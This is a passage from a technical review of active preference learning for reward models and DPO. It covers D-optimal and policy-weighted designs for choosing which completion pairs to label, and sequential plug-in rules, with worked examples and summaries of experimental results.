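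### Designing what the model generates

A design can only use differences between completions that are in the pool. If a model writes eight nearly identical completions, the difference vectors for all 28 pairs are close to zero, so labeling any of them provides little information.

*Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd et al., 2026) therefore designs the generation itself. The task is to learn one user's taste in images. Four generators each write a short prompt for an image model. The prompts grow over six steps, and after each step the user picks the best of the four resulting images.

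A vocabulary of 1,000 words or phrases gives 10¹⁸ possible six-step prompts, which is too many to list. Schacht and colleagues optimise how often each generator uses each word at each step, which takes only 24,000 numbers. They set the unknown probability that the user picks a given image to 1/4. The expected information then depends only on the word frequencies, and the objective is concave in them.

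Frank-Wolfe still applies, but each step now finds the generator that would improve the objective fastest instead of searching a list for the best candidate. This is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with the gradient as the reward. The objective is the average prediction variance over a set of typical prompts.

In one test, GPT-4.1-mini stood in for the user and chose images to match ten styles, such as watercolour or cyberpunk. After training on the designed queries, the fitted model predicted about 60% of GPT-4.1-mini's choices among four new images, compared with 25% for random guessing. With fewer training queries, accuracy stayed near 60% for designed queries but dropped for randomly generated ones.

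Schacht and colleagues also removed the fixed vocabulary. They trained four copies of the small language model GPT-2 to write prompts freely, rewarding them for the log-determinant of the information. The copies ended up writing four clearly different kinds of prompt.

This version is the closest to what a developer would do with completions. However, D-optimality favours extreme pairs, so training a model to raise the log-determinant can reward strange text. A fixed pool limits this risk. A developer could also use a KL penalty to keep the generator close to the starting model, as in ordinary post-training, though the designed completions would then be less varied.

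### The price of fixing the design in advance

When the design is fixed in advance, a developer can order every label in one batch, and annotators can work in parallel without waiting for a model to be retrained between pairs.

A design computed from embeddings alone leaves out the win-rate weights. Liu, Shi and Sun object in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) that such a design is not guaranteed to be optimal. Pairs with long difference vectors tend to have lopsided win rates, so a constant weight overstates the value of these pairs, which D-optimality already favours.

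In the earlier citation example, the most informative pair differed by three citations. With a constant weight of 1/4, a pair that differs by six appears to carry 9 units of information, four times as much as the pair that differs by three. It actually carries 0.29 units, less than half as much as the pair that differs by three.

If no reward gap in the pool exceeds 2, a design computed with a constant weight needs at most 2.4 times as many labels as the locally optimal design. Every true Bradley-Terry weight then lies between 0.105 and 0.25, so the design is at least 0.105/0.25 = 42% efficient by the D-criterion. Scheid and colleagues assume that all vectors have length at most 1, which keeps every gap within this limit. If gaps can reach 4, the design may need up to 14 times as many labels.

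Mukherjee and colleagues measured the actual loss from not knowing the win rates in their artificial problem with 36 features, using pairs and 500 labels. Dope's largest prediction error was 15.8, compared with 9.2 for an ideal design computed from the true η, which no developer could know. This squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so Dope would need about 70% more labels to match the ideal design. The difference in ranking loss was smaller, 0.107 against 0.092.

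A developer can recover some of this before buying any labels by leaving out pairs with extremely long difference vectors or pairs that an existing reward model scores as one-sided. Estimating the win rates from the first labels can increase the prediction error if there are too few of them. When Mukherjee and colleagues recomputed the design after 100 labels, the largest prediction error was six times Dope's.

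## Updating the choice of pairs as labels arrive

A developer needs win rates to find the most informative pairs, but win rates depend on the reward weights that the labels are meant to estimate. A design fixed in advance avoids this problem by assuming that both responses in every pair are equally likely to win. A sequential design can start with the same assumption, then use the labels from each batch to choose the next batch of pairs.

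### From pilot labels to the next batch

The loop has five steps:

1. Label a pilot batch, chosen at random or by a design computed from embeddings alone.
2. Fit the reward model.
3. Use the fitted weights η̂ to estimate the win rate p̂ of every unlabelled pair.
4. Choose the next batch as if these estimates were correct.
5. Label that batch, refit the model to all the labels so far, and return to step 3 until the budget runs out.

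Statisticians call this a plug-in design, because the estimates take the place of the unknown true values.

In the earlier greedy example, the information matrix M was diag(4, 1), and the pair (1,1) ranked first when every pair counted as a tie. Suppose the pilot labels give estimated weights of 1.94 and 1. The pair (1,1) then has an estimated gap of 2.94 and a win rate of 95%, so its weight falls from 0.25 to 0.048. One more label on it multiplies the determinant by only 1 + 0.048 × 1.25 = 1.06, down from 1.31. The pair (0,1) has an estimated win rate of 73% and a factor of 1.20, so it becomes the best choice. The example leaves M unchanged for simplicity, but in practice refitting also changes the weights of the labels already collected, so the developer should recompute M.

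The pilot batch has to be fairly large for these estimates to help. By the equivalence theorem, a D-optimal design with n labels on near-ties estimates its worst-predicted gap with a variance of 4k/n, where k is the number of features. The standard error of that gap is therefore 1 with four labels per feature and 0.5 with sixteen. An error of 1 makes a tie look like a 73% win rate and understates the weight of its label by about a fifth. Reaching a standard error of even 1 takes over 16,000 labels with 4,096 features, but only 256 with 64 features.

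Mukherjee and colleagues recomputed their design after 100 labels. They had 36 features, so this was fewer than three labels per feature. The formula gives a standard error of 1.2, which may partly explain why their prediction error rose sixfold.

An early mistake can also be permanent. Suppose only one pair in the pool differs in a certain feature, its true win rate is 73%, and the pilot batch includes four labels on it. The better completion has a 29% chance of winning all four. If it does, the estimated win rate without a prior is 100% and the weight of a further label is zero, so a plug-in rule never selects the pair again and the estimate stays wrong.

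One remedy is to average the weight p(1 − p) over the plausible gaps instead of using only the best estimate. In the example, this raises the factor for (1,1) from 1.06 to 1.08 and lowers the factor for (0,1) from 1.20 to 1.18, so (0,1) still comes first. *Adaptive Pairwise Comparison for Educational Measurement* (Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma, 2020) also accounts for uncertainty about the scores when choosing pairs.

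### Seven ways to score a batch

*Active Reward Modeling* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025), the conference version of *Reviving The Classics*, compared random selection with seven other rules. Each rule scores sets of candidate pairs, and the developer labels the highest-scoring set. In the table, z is a pair's difference vector and Δ̂ is its estimated reward gap.

| Rule | Score of a set of pairs | Origin |
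|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Σ [−p̂ log p̂ − (1 − p̂) log(1 − p̂)] | heuristic |
| Maximum difference | Σ of the absolute value of Δ̂ | heuristic |
| Determinant without win rates | det Σ z zᵀ | D-optimality with constant noise |
| D-optimal with estimated win rates | det Σ p̂(1 − p̂) z zᵀ | D-optimality for Bradley-Terry |
| Past-aware D-optimal | det [M + Σ p̂(1 − p̂) z zᵀ], where M comes from past labels | Bayesian D-optimality |
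| Coreset | no simple formula; seeks a small set that gives nearly the same model as the full data | data compression |
| BatchBALD | mutual information between the labels and the model's parameters | Bayesian design |

The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) likewise separates selection by Fisher information from selection by heuristic scores. The two heuristics in the table score each pair separately and add up the scores, so they do not account for two pairs in a batch giving the same information. They also depend on the difference vector only through its effect on the predicted gap.

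Here are the scores for the three pairs in the example, plus a fourth pair whose completions are almost identical. The last two columns give the factor by which one label multiplies the determinant of M.

| Difference vector | Estimated win rate | Entropy, in bits | Estimated gap | Factor if all pairs are ties | Factor with estimated win rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 87% | 0.55 | 1.94 | 1.06 | 1.03 |
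| (0,1) | 73% | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.20 |
| (1,1) | 95% | 0.29 | 2.94 | 1.31 | 1.06 |
| (0,0.1) | 52% | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The entropy rule chooses the near-identical pair, whose label would add almost no information. The maximum-difference rule and the determinant rule without win rates both choose (1,1). Only the determinant rule with estimated win rates chooses (0,1).

Counting past labels matters when earlier batches were uneven. Suppose the next batch has ten labels to divide between (1,0) and (0,1), and both pairs are near-ties. A D-optimal design computed from the new batch alone assigns five labels to each pair. A design that also counts past labels assigns all ten to (0,1), because M already contains four times as much information about the first weight as about the second.

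Finding the best batch exactly would mean searching an enormous number of sets, so Shen and colleagues instead start as if they had labelled the whole pool. They calculate how quickly the determinant would fall as they reduced each pair's share, and keep the pairs with the largest values. For the D-optimal rules, this ranks pairs by p̂(1 − p̂)zᵀM⁻¹z, with M computed from the whole pool, so one pass is enough.

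The shortcut can choose redundant pairs. In a pool with ten copies of (1,0) and two of (0,1), all near-ties, each copy of (1,0) has a value of 0.1 and each copy of (0,1) has a value of 0.5. A developer with two labels would use both on (0,1) and learn nothing about the first feature. Shen and colleagues also describe drawing pairs at random in proportion to these values, which on average divides the labels equally between the two features. Greedy selection avoids the redundancy by recomputing the gain after each choice.

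### Expected reduction in entropy

BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement, starts from a probability distribution over the unknown weights. The value of a label is the amount by which it is expected to reduce the entropy of that distribution:

H(label) − E[ H(label | η) ]

The first term is the entropy of the predicted label, which the entropy rule uses on its own. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if η were known, which comes only from the annotator's noise. For two identical completions, both terms are one bit, so the score is zero. According to Stanford's course slides, a good question is one that a person can answer clearly but whose answer is uncertain under the model. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) also discusses using this score to choose comparisons for reward models.

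If the distribution over η is normal, its entropy is a constant plus half the logarithm of the determinant of its covariance Σ. A label on a pair with weight w then reduces the entropy by about

½ · log(1 + w · zᵀΣz)

Under the normal approximation, the expected reduction in entropy is half the gain in log-determinant, so the past-aware D-optimal rule chooses the same pairs as a rule that maximises this reduction.

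The approximation is good when the gap is already well estimated, but poor when the gap is very uncertain. For a gap with mean 0 and variance 4, the formula gives 0.5 bits, while the exact value under Bradley-Terry is about 0.33. For a variance of 100, the formula gives 2.35 bits, although a label can provide at most one bit. D-optimality therefore overvalues pairs with long difference vectors in the first few batches, even when the win rates are right.

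BatchBALD applies the exact score to a whole batch, so it counts shared information only once, but it needs a distribution over the entire network's parameters. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) warns that approximations to such distributions are biased, particularly in large language models, and adds a second term that favours a varied set of prompts. Last-layer D-optimality needs only a normal approximation for the final layer's weights. Shen and colleagues suggest this may be why it is more stable.

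*Adaptive Paired Comparison Design* (Glickman and Jensen, 2005) applied the same principle to tournaments, treating the schedule as a Bayesian design. It chooses pairings that maximise the expected Kullback-Leibler divergence from the prior to the posterior distribution of the players' strengths, which equals the mutual information. Each player can play only one game per round, so an algorithm from graph theory finds the best complete set of non-overlapping pairs. The posterior after each round becomes the prior for the next.

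Glickman and Jensen tested their method in simulations against random pairing and a system used in chess tournaments. It compared well with both in tournaments of at least 16 rounds, but most chess tournaments have fewer than ten. A developer could use the same method to schedule comparisons between checkpoints. *D-optimal adaptive comparative judgment* similarly chooses pairs of exam scripts by D-optimality under the Bradley-Terry model, and notes that many existing adaptive methods lack a formal basis.

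### Eight rules on Anthropic's data

Shen and colleagues tested all eight rules on two public Anthropic datasets, one on helpfulness and one on harmlessness. Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and LLaMA 3 8B generated the completions. The training data had 40,000 prompts with ten completions each. An existing reward model replaced the annotators, which made it affordable to repeat every experiment with five random seeds.

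In each round, the researchers drew 500 prompts at random. Each prompt had ten completions, which make 45 pairs, so there were 22,500 possible comparisons. They drew 20,000 of these as the candidate pool, then used a rule to choose a batch of 125, 250, 500 or 1,000 pairs. After labelling, they retrained the whole reward model, a small network with three hidden layers that takes embeddings as its input.

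The last hidden layer had 64 units, so the D-optimal rules used 64 features. Even the smallest batch had almost twice as many labels as features. By the earlier formula, two or three such batches are enough to estimate the win rates roughly.

The researchers tested the learned model on 2,000 prompts with 500 completions each. They measured how closely its ranking of each prompt's completions matched the stand-in's ranking, and how the stand-in scored the completion that the learned model ranked first.

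The two D-optimal rules with estimated win rates performed best on both measures. Results from the alternatives varied much more, and their training was sometimes erratic. Doubling the number of prompts per round or the number of hidden units did not change the ranking. In a separate two-dimensional example, the D-optimal rule often compared many points with a single anchor, much like the star designs for free scores.

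Smaller batches improved the results of both D-optimal rules because the estimated win rates were more up to date. The other rules showed no clear trend with batch size. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend small batches and frequent retraining for reward models built on embeddings.

This is good evidence that win-rate weights help when there are few features and the judge's labels are consistent with a single score, but weaker evidence that they help with human labels, which may not follow a single score.

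*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* compared how selection rules perform as labels accumulate, using batches of 50 on Anthropic data and averaging the results over 50 runs. A D-optimal design computed from embeddings alone did well early, but its gains slowed because it never used the labels. Uncertainty sampling, which uses the labels, started slowly and caught up later. The paper's own rule combines a term for each and did well throughout. A developer could get much of the same benefit by using a fixed design for the pilot batch and then choosing pairs by their estimated win rates.

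### Comparing completions of different prompts

Shen and colleagues also let the rules pair completions of different prompts. The 5,000 completions in a round then formed about 12.5 million pairs (the paper gives 25 million, counting each pair in both orders), from which they again drew a random 20,000 as candidates. In most cases the reward model learned more from the same number of labels. Every rule benefited, the entropy rule most.

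A likely reason is that completions of the same prompt tend to be similar. When the entropy rule selects a near-tie within a prompt, the two completions may be versions of the same answer. Nearly tied answers to different prompts are more likely to differ in many features, so a label comparing them carries more information. Cross-prompt labels also show how one prompt's completions score against another's, though this isn't necessary for policy training.

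A reward model acting as the judge can easily compare completions of different prompts, because it has already scored every completion on one scale. People would have to read two prompts instead of one and decide whether a good answer about chemistry is better than a good poem. Shen and colleagues argue that these comparisons make sense if a single scale exists and similar prompts, such as two that differ by one word but mean the same thing, have similar rewards. They acknowledge that rewards might vary too abruptly between prompts for labels on one to help with another. A cautious developer could compare completions across prompts only when the prompts are closely related.

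### Choosing pairs with large predicted gaps

An earlier rule for DPO, from *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024), does almost the opposite of D-optimality. It selects pairs in which the current model strongly favors one response, in the hope of finding cases where the model is confidently wrong.

Their full rule has two stages. In the summarisation experiment, they drew 8,192 prompts, estimated the language model's uncertainty about what to write from eight completions per prompt, and kept the 2,048 prompts with the highest uncertainty. They then generated a pair of completions for each of these prompts and labelled the 128 pairs with the largest gaps in DPO's implied rewards. The first stage uses uncertainty about the text of the completion, which differs from the entropy of a predicted label in the table of rules.

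The argument comes from the gradient of DPO, in which each label's effect on the model is multiplied by the probability the model gave to the opposite label. If the model predicts a reward gap of 3, this multiplier is 0.95 when the label contradicts the prediction and 0.05 when it agrees. If the model predicts a tie, the multiplier is 0.5 for either label.

If the model's probabilities are accurate, the average multiplier is 2p(1 − p), which is highest at a tie and only 0.09 at a gap of 3. A pair with a predicted gap of 3 has a higher average multiplier than a tie only if the model is wrong about such pairs more than half the time. The gradient also depends on how much the two completions differ, and they may differ more in pairs with large gaps. Still, the argument for choosing large gaps depends on the model being overconfident. Muldrew and colleagues did find that their rule selected many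 pairs on which the model was confidently wrong.

They trained a GPT-2 model with 774 million parameters to continue film reviews positively (IMDB), and a Pythia model with 805 million parameters to summarise Reddit posts (TLDR). GPT-4 supplied the labels and judged the results. The table gives win rates averaged over nine seeds, against the initial model for IMDB and against human summaries for TLDR.

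| Task | Labels | Random | Uncertain prompts | Large gaps | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 128 | 67% | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| IMDB | 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| IMDB | 512 | 84% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| IMDB | 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| TLDR | 128 | 51% | 51% | 52% | 53% |
| TLDR | 256 | 55% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| TLDR | 384 | 55% | 56% | 58% | 59% |
| TLDR | 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

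How the first 128 pairs were chosen made no clear difference, because the model that ranked them had not yet learned anything about the judge's preferences. After that, choosing pairs with large gaps raised the win rate by one to six percentage points. On IMDB, the two-stage rule with 512 labels did slightly better than random selection with 768. The first stage did not help consistently, so Muldrew and colleagues recommend using the gap alone.

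These are small models at an early stage of training, when confident mistakes are common. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested a similar two-stage rule on more recent models and found that random selection was hard to beat. Maximum difference also did worse than the D-optimal rules in Shen and colleagues' experiments.

### Active DPO

Kveton, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, apply D-optimality to DPO directly. They assume that the log-probability of each completion is linear in the features of the model's last layer, apart from a constant for each prompt. With policy weights θ, the predicted win rate is

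p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(θ · z − b)))

where b is the logarithm of how much more likely the first completion is than the second under the reference model. A pair is therefore a predicted tie when the trained model favours the first completion exactly as much as the reference model does. If training starts from the reference model, every pair starts as a tie.

A label's information about θ is the same matrix as for a reward model, multiplied by β². The algorithm, ADPO, starts from a weak prior. At each round it refits θ and greedily picks the next pair to label. It can label each pair only once. (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) uses the same name for a different method, which requests labels on uncertain pairs and lets the model label the rest itself.)

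Refitting after every label would be too slow, so in their experiments Kveton and colleagues refit only after 2, 4, 8, 16 labels and so on. They also choose from 256 random candidates at each round instead of the whole pool. This probably loses little, since 256 random candidates have a 92% chance of including at least one of the best 1%.

Kveton and colleagues prove that the largest error in any predicted gap across the pool is at most of order k/√n, up to logarithmic factors, the same rate as in the regret bound of Scheid and colleagues. The proof accounts for each choice depending on earlier labels, but it needs a varied pool. ADPO cannot repeat a pair, so it could run out of informative ones. The theorem assumes that the best remaining pair is never much worse than the best pair overall, but they do not derive a limit on how much worse it can get.

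The first ADPO experiments used image embeddings with 384 features, 65,536 candidate pairs and simulated preferences. A second version of the algorithm, ADPO+, estimates the win rates from labels on the entire pool before choosing a subset. This saves training time but not annotation, and it shows how well the rule works when the win-rate estimates are nearly right. On one image dataset, ADPO+ needed fewer than 8,192 labels to match the largest error of random selection with 32,768. It needed fewer than 16,384 to match a D-optimal rule that ignores win rates, so good win-rate estimates at least halved the number of labels needed. ADPO, which learns the win rates as labels arrive, was never worse than the baselines on largest error, and with enough labels it was better on every measure.

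The results on language models are less clear. Kveton and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 and Phi-3 on pairs chosen from 5,000 Nectar prompts, with 4,096 features. ADPO+ had the best likelihood and the largest gaps between preferred and rejected completions, and ADPO was in the top three of five methods for larger samples. Accuracy showed no clear pattern, which they attribute to the many pairs of similar quality. The experiment also left little room for selection, because 4,096 labels, only one per feature, already cover 82% of the pool. *ActiveDPO* criticizes the assumption of linear rewards and proposes a selection rule for non-linear ones.

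### What the updates cost

A developer who restarts training after every batch trains on the early labels repeatedly. With T equal batches, this takes (T + 1)/2 times as much training as a single fit, or 3.5 times as much for the six batches that Muldrew and colleagues used on IMDB. They accepted this because they assumed that labels cost more than fine-tuning. Refitting each time the number of labels doubles, as ADPO does, takes less than twice as much training as a single fit, but the estimates become stale, and by the 4,000th label ADPO still relies on a model fitted to the first 2,048.

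In Shen and colleagues' setup, a budget of 10,000 labels in batches of 125 requires 80 fits, which together take about 40 times as much training as a single fit on all 10,000 labels. Each fit takes at most a few minutes because the network is small and the embeddings never change. Retraining changes the last-layer features, so the developer has to recompute the difference vectors of old and new pairs. When the whole language model is trained, each update also requires running it again on the candidate pool. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* describes frequent updates of this kind as requiring too much computation to be practical.

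Annotators may also have to wait between batches. The smaller contract that Lambert describes has weekly deliveries over about six weeks, so a developer could update the choice of pairs about five times. The first batch could follow a fixed design, and each later one could use the past-aware D-optimal rule with a final layer of perhaps 64 features. An AI judge returns labels with almost no delay, so a developer could use much smaller batches.

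## Designing for correct rankings or for the trained policy

The designs described so far mostly aim to estimate the reward weights η precisely. Developers usually use these weights only to decide which of two completions is better or to train a policy, and many errors in η change neither the choice nor the policy.

*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) is an early answer to this objection. Its method lets the user choose a measure of how similarly two reward functions behave, then picks the question that should make the remaining plausible reward functions agree most closely on that measure. The paper leaves models with many parameters, such as deep networks, to future work. For language models, researchers have since proposed one criterion for correct rankings and another for a good policy.

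### Pairs whose winner is already clear

*Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment* (Zhao and Jun, 2026; later retitled *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*) defines the task as deciding which completion is better in every pair of the pool. Suppose one pair has an estimated gap of 2.5, with a confidence interval from 1.0 to 4.0, and another has an estimated gap of 0.3, with an interval from −0.5 to 1.1. The first interval is almost twice as wide, so a rule that minimises the largest variance would start with that pair. But the whole interval lies above zero, so we already know which completion is better, and more labels would only show by how much. The second interval includes zero, so either completion in that pair could still be the better one.

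D-optimality has the same problem because it rewards precision about every gap, including gaps whose sign is clear. Zhao and Jun therefore divide each pair's uncertainty by its reward gap. In squared form, their criterion is

ρ = min over designs of max over pairs of zᵢᵀM⁻¹zᵢ / Δᵢ²

where M is the average information in one label. After n labels the variance of an estimated gap is zᵢᵀM⁻¹zᵢ/n, so with the best design every gap is at least c times its standard error once n reaches c²ρ.

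Suppose the pool has ten pairs, and the two responses in each pair differ by one unit in a feature that no other pair uses. Nine pairs have a gap of 1 and the tenth has a gap of 0.2. Making every gap twice its standard error takes about 20 labels for each of the nine pairs and about 404 for the tenth, or about 590 in total. D-optimality gives every pair the same number of labels, so it needs about 4,040 to reach the same precision. G-optimality makes the ten variances equal and needs about 4,980.

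### What the guarantee costs

Zhao and Jun build an algorithm on this criterion:

1. Label a warm-up batch chosen by a G-optimal design, and fit the reward weights.
2. Use the fitted weights to compute a design that makes the gaps of all undecided pairs precise. Any pair in the pool may receive labels if they help.
3. Label that batch, refit, and drop every pair whose estimated gap exceeds a threshold. Halve the threshold and return to step 2 until no undecided pairs remain.
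4. Collect a second, fresh set of labels on all the pairs labelled in step 3, and fit the final model to the fresh labels only.

The last step is expensive, but it is necessary because the confidence bound holds only if the choice of pairs did not depend on the labels used in the fit.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the final model ranks every pair correctly. The number of labels is at most a constant times ρ, plus terms that grow with the square of the number of features, up to logarithmic factors. Earlier guarantees, such as the k/√n bound of Scheid and colleagues, do not depend on how close the pairs in the pool are.

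Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound. Any method with the same reliability needs, on average, at least

8κ · ρ · log(1/(2.4δ))

labels, where κ is the weight p(1 − p) of a label at the largest gap in the pool. The upper and lower bounds therefore both grow in proportion to ρ, but they can be very far apart in practice. In the ten-pair example ρ is about 147, so with δ at 5% the lower bound is about 490 labels. The formula for the warm-up batch alone gives 1.9 million.

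Ties are also a problem for the criterion. If two completions are equally good, ρ is infinite because no number of labels can show which is better.

### The greedy version

The simpler version labels the pair with the largest remaining uncertainty, which is the half-width of its confidence interval minus the size of its estimated gap. If this number is negative, the interval excludes zero and the pair needs no more labels. Here are the two pairs from before and a third whose gap is small but well estimated:

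| Pair | Estimated gap | Half-width | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A rule based only on width chooses A. Uncertainty sampling, which selects the smallest estimated gap, chooses C. The greedy rule chooses B.

This rule had the highest test accuracy in the Anthropic experiment described earlier, in which D-optimal selection stalled after a good start. Zhao and Jun attribute the stall to their D-optimal baseline ignoring the labels, but the formula they print for it uses the current estimate of the weights, which depends on the labels. If they ran the baseline as printed, it may instead have stalled because, as their theory suggests, D-optimality keeps refining its estimates of gaps whose sign is already clear.

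The dataset has one fixed label per pair, so asking about a close pair again would return the same answer. The experiment therefore couldn't test the theory's main recommendation, which is to collect many labels on the closest pairs.

A later experiment tested whether the learned reward models pick better completions. For each of 1,000 new prompts, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote eight completions, each reward model chose one, and two larger reward models scored the choice. The greedy rule scored higher than all five baselines at three labelling budgets. Its lead over D-optimal selection was among the smaller ones, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

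The experiments tested the full algorithm only on artificial data, with 75 warm-up labels instead of the number in the theorem. The pool had 60 pairs with wide gaps and 40 close pairs that all differed in nearly the same way. Uncertainty sampling did much worse than the other methods because it used its labels on the close pairs and learned little about the other features.

Zhao and Jun object to measuring a reward model only by whether it finds the best completion, because it could still misorder the rest. But that order matters little when the policy rarely generates the lower-ranked completions, as in the first section's example. The paper leaves open how a reward model's accuracy affects the language model trained with it.

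### Errors that change the policy

Han and colleagues start from the trained policy. If π* is the best policy, any other policy π falls short of it by exactly

J(π*) − J(π) = β · KL(π ‖ π*)

averaged over prompts. When π comes from slightly wrong parameters θ̂, this is approximately

(β/2) · (θ̂ − θ)ᵀ I (θ̂ − θ)

where I is the policy's own information matrix. With linear scores, I is the covariance of the feature vectors of the completions that the policy writes for a prompt, averaged over prompts. An error in a feature that hardly varies among those completions has little effect on the policy.

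Labels reduce the error in θ̂ according to the design's information matrix Σ = Σ Dᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ, where gᵢ is β times the pair's difference vector. (This Σ is not the covariance matrix that had the same symbol earlier.) Han and colleagues prove that the expected shortfall is at least

(β/2) · tr(I Σ⁻) / n

averaged over a prior for θ, and that with high probability the shortfall of a DPO-trained policy is at most a constant times tr(I Σ⁻)/n. Σ⁻ is the inverse of Σ restricted to the directions that comparisons can identify. The design that minimises the trace is their recommended choice.

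These bounds are called matching because both contain the same trace, but for linear scores with 128 features and a 5% chance of failure, the upper bound's constant is at least 41,000 times the lower bound's. We therefore can't conclude from the bounds alone that a design with half the trace trains a better policy.

A large-sample calculation gives better support for the criterion. With many labels, the expected shortfall approaches (β/2) · tr(I M⁻¹)/n, where M is Σ with each pair's term multiplied by its win-rate weight. Leaving out the weights, as Han and colleagues do, makes little difference if all the gaps are small.

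The trace also equals half the average of zᵀΣ⁻z over pairs of completions drawn from the trained policy. It is therefore a version of the criterion suggested earlier for reward models, the average variance of predicted gaps over realistic pairs, with these pairs as the realistic ones. Like that average, the trace doesn't depend on the units of the features.

### From A-optimality to a weighted version

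When one prompt has d completions with free scores, I has πᵢ(1 − πᵢ) on the diagonal and −πᵢπⱼ elsewhere, where πᵢ is the probability that the policy writes completion i. The trace then becomes

tr(I Σ⁻) = Σ πᵢπⱼ · Vᵢⱼ, summed over all pairs

where Vᵢⱼ is proportional to the variance of the estimated gap between i and j if all labels are equally noisy. If the policy is uniform, every product πᵢπⱼ is 1/d², and the sum equals tr(Σ⁻)/d. Minimising it is A-optimality. For any other policy, the criterion is a weighted form of A-optimality in which a gap matters more if the policy often writes both completions.

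For the three completions from the first section, with scores of 3, 0.1 and 0, the best design depends heavily on its purpose. With a uniform reference policy and β = 1, the best policy produces them 91%, 5% and 4.5% of the time. The table gives the best label shares for each criterion, computed from the true scores and including win-rate weights. The last two columns, one for each purpose, give the number of labels each design needs as a multiple of the number the best design for that purpose needs.

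| Design | Share for 1-2 | Share for 1-3 | Share for 2-3 | Labels for a correct ranking | Labels for a good policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and Jun's criterion | 0.6% | 0% | 99.4% | 1 | 111 |
| D-optimal | 37% | 15% | 48% | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Equal shares | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Policy criterion | 46% | 39% | 15% | 5.2 | 1 |

A developer who wants a good policy would waste almost all of the labels by using the ranking criterion here. Dividing the labels equally requires only 13% more of them than the best design for the policy.

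The best policy is unknown before labelling, so Han and colleagues compute I from the reference policy. They prove that this does little harm if the best policy is close to the reference. In the example, the reference is uniform, so their method gives equal shares and does the same 13% worse. A smaller β lets the trained policy move further from the reference, which makes the substitution less accurate.

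*Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) also weights reward errors by their effect on the policy. It counts only the information about human rewards that remains after estimating the judge's bias, and shows that skipping this adjustment in the design can lead to a worse policy.

### Tests of the policy criterion

In simulations with a known reward, Han and colleagues found that designs computed from the reference policy did almost as well as those computed from the true parameters. Drawing pairs in proportion to how often the reference policy generates them did poorly because it repeatedly compared the same few common completions.

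They also compared their design with Dope and ActiveDPO, using 200 prompts, 16 completions per prompt and 12 features. With their design, the policy's shortfall was 4–44% lower than with Dope and 58–61% lower than with ActiveDPO. If the shortfall is inversely proportional to the number of labels, Dope would need between 1.04 and 1.8 times as many labels to match their design. ActiveDPO would need about 2.5 times as many, but it is an adaptive method and here had to choose all its pairs in one batch.

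For the language-model experiments, they represented each completion by the model's last hidden state and fitted a linear approximation to the reference policy's log-probabilities. They used this approximation to estimate I, then computed the design with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm.

The first experiment fine-tuned GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, using 175 labels. In the first version, the design chose 175 of 1,000 prompts with two completions each. The second version was the experiment from the first section, with one labelled pair per prompt. The designed data gave a better trade-off between reward and distance from the reference policy in both versions, over 30 runs of the first and 80 of the second.

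The second experiment trained Pythia-2.8B on 80,400 or 96,480 of the 160,800 pairs in Anthropic's data. GPT-4.1 compared the trained model's answers with the dataset's preferred answers, and the designed data gave higher win rates at both dataset sizes and all three sampling temperatures.

Both experiments used weak baselines. The film-review experiment used the first 175 prompts in the pool or the first two completions for each prompt. The Anthropic experiment used the first 80,400 or 96,480 pairs in the file, which are a random sample only if the file's order is random. Neither experiment included Dope, a D-optimal design or an adaptive rule, so the gains don't show that weighting by the policy matters. Any design that avoids redundant pairs might have done as well.

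The Anthropic test also provides little evidence about whether selection saves labels. Before DPO, Han and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the preferred answer from every training pair, so all 160,800 labels had already influenced it. Two independent selections of half the pool would share about half their pairs, which limits how much a selection rule can help. With 500 test prompts per temperature, each win rate has a standard error of about two percentage points.

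### Changing how completions are sampled

Han and colleagues choose among completions that the reference policy has already written, but a developer can also change how the model generates them. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) finds that sampling high-quality completions more often strengthens DPO's gradient and speeds up learning. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) extends the analysis to preferences that need not follow the Bradley-Terry model, and proves that DPO still has a unique optimum if every completion has some chance of being sampled.

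Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF* (policy-interpolated learning for aligned feedback), derive a sampling rule from a mismatch between two gradients. In DPO's gradient, each pair contributes the difference between its true and predicted win rates. In the gradient of J, it contributes the difference between its true and predicted reward gaps. A small error in a gap changes the win rate by only w times as much, where w is the label's weight, so DPO gives lopsided pairs too little influence. Sampling pairs in proportion to 1/w corrects this. Under Bradley-Terry,

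1/w = 2 + exp(Δ) + exp(−Δ)

The 2 corresponds to drawing both completions from the current policy π. The exponentials correspond to drawing one completion from a policy proportional to π · exp(r) and the other from a policy proportional to π · exp(−r), where r is DPO's implied reward. In practice, PILAF uses each method half the time.

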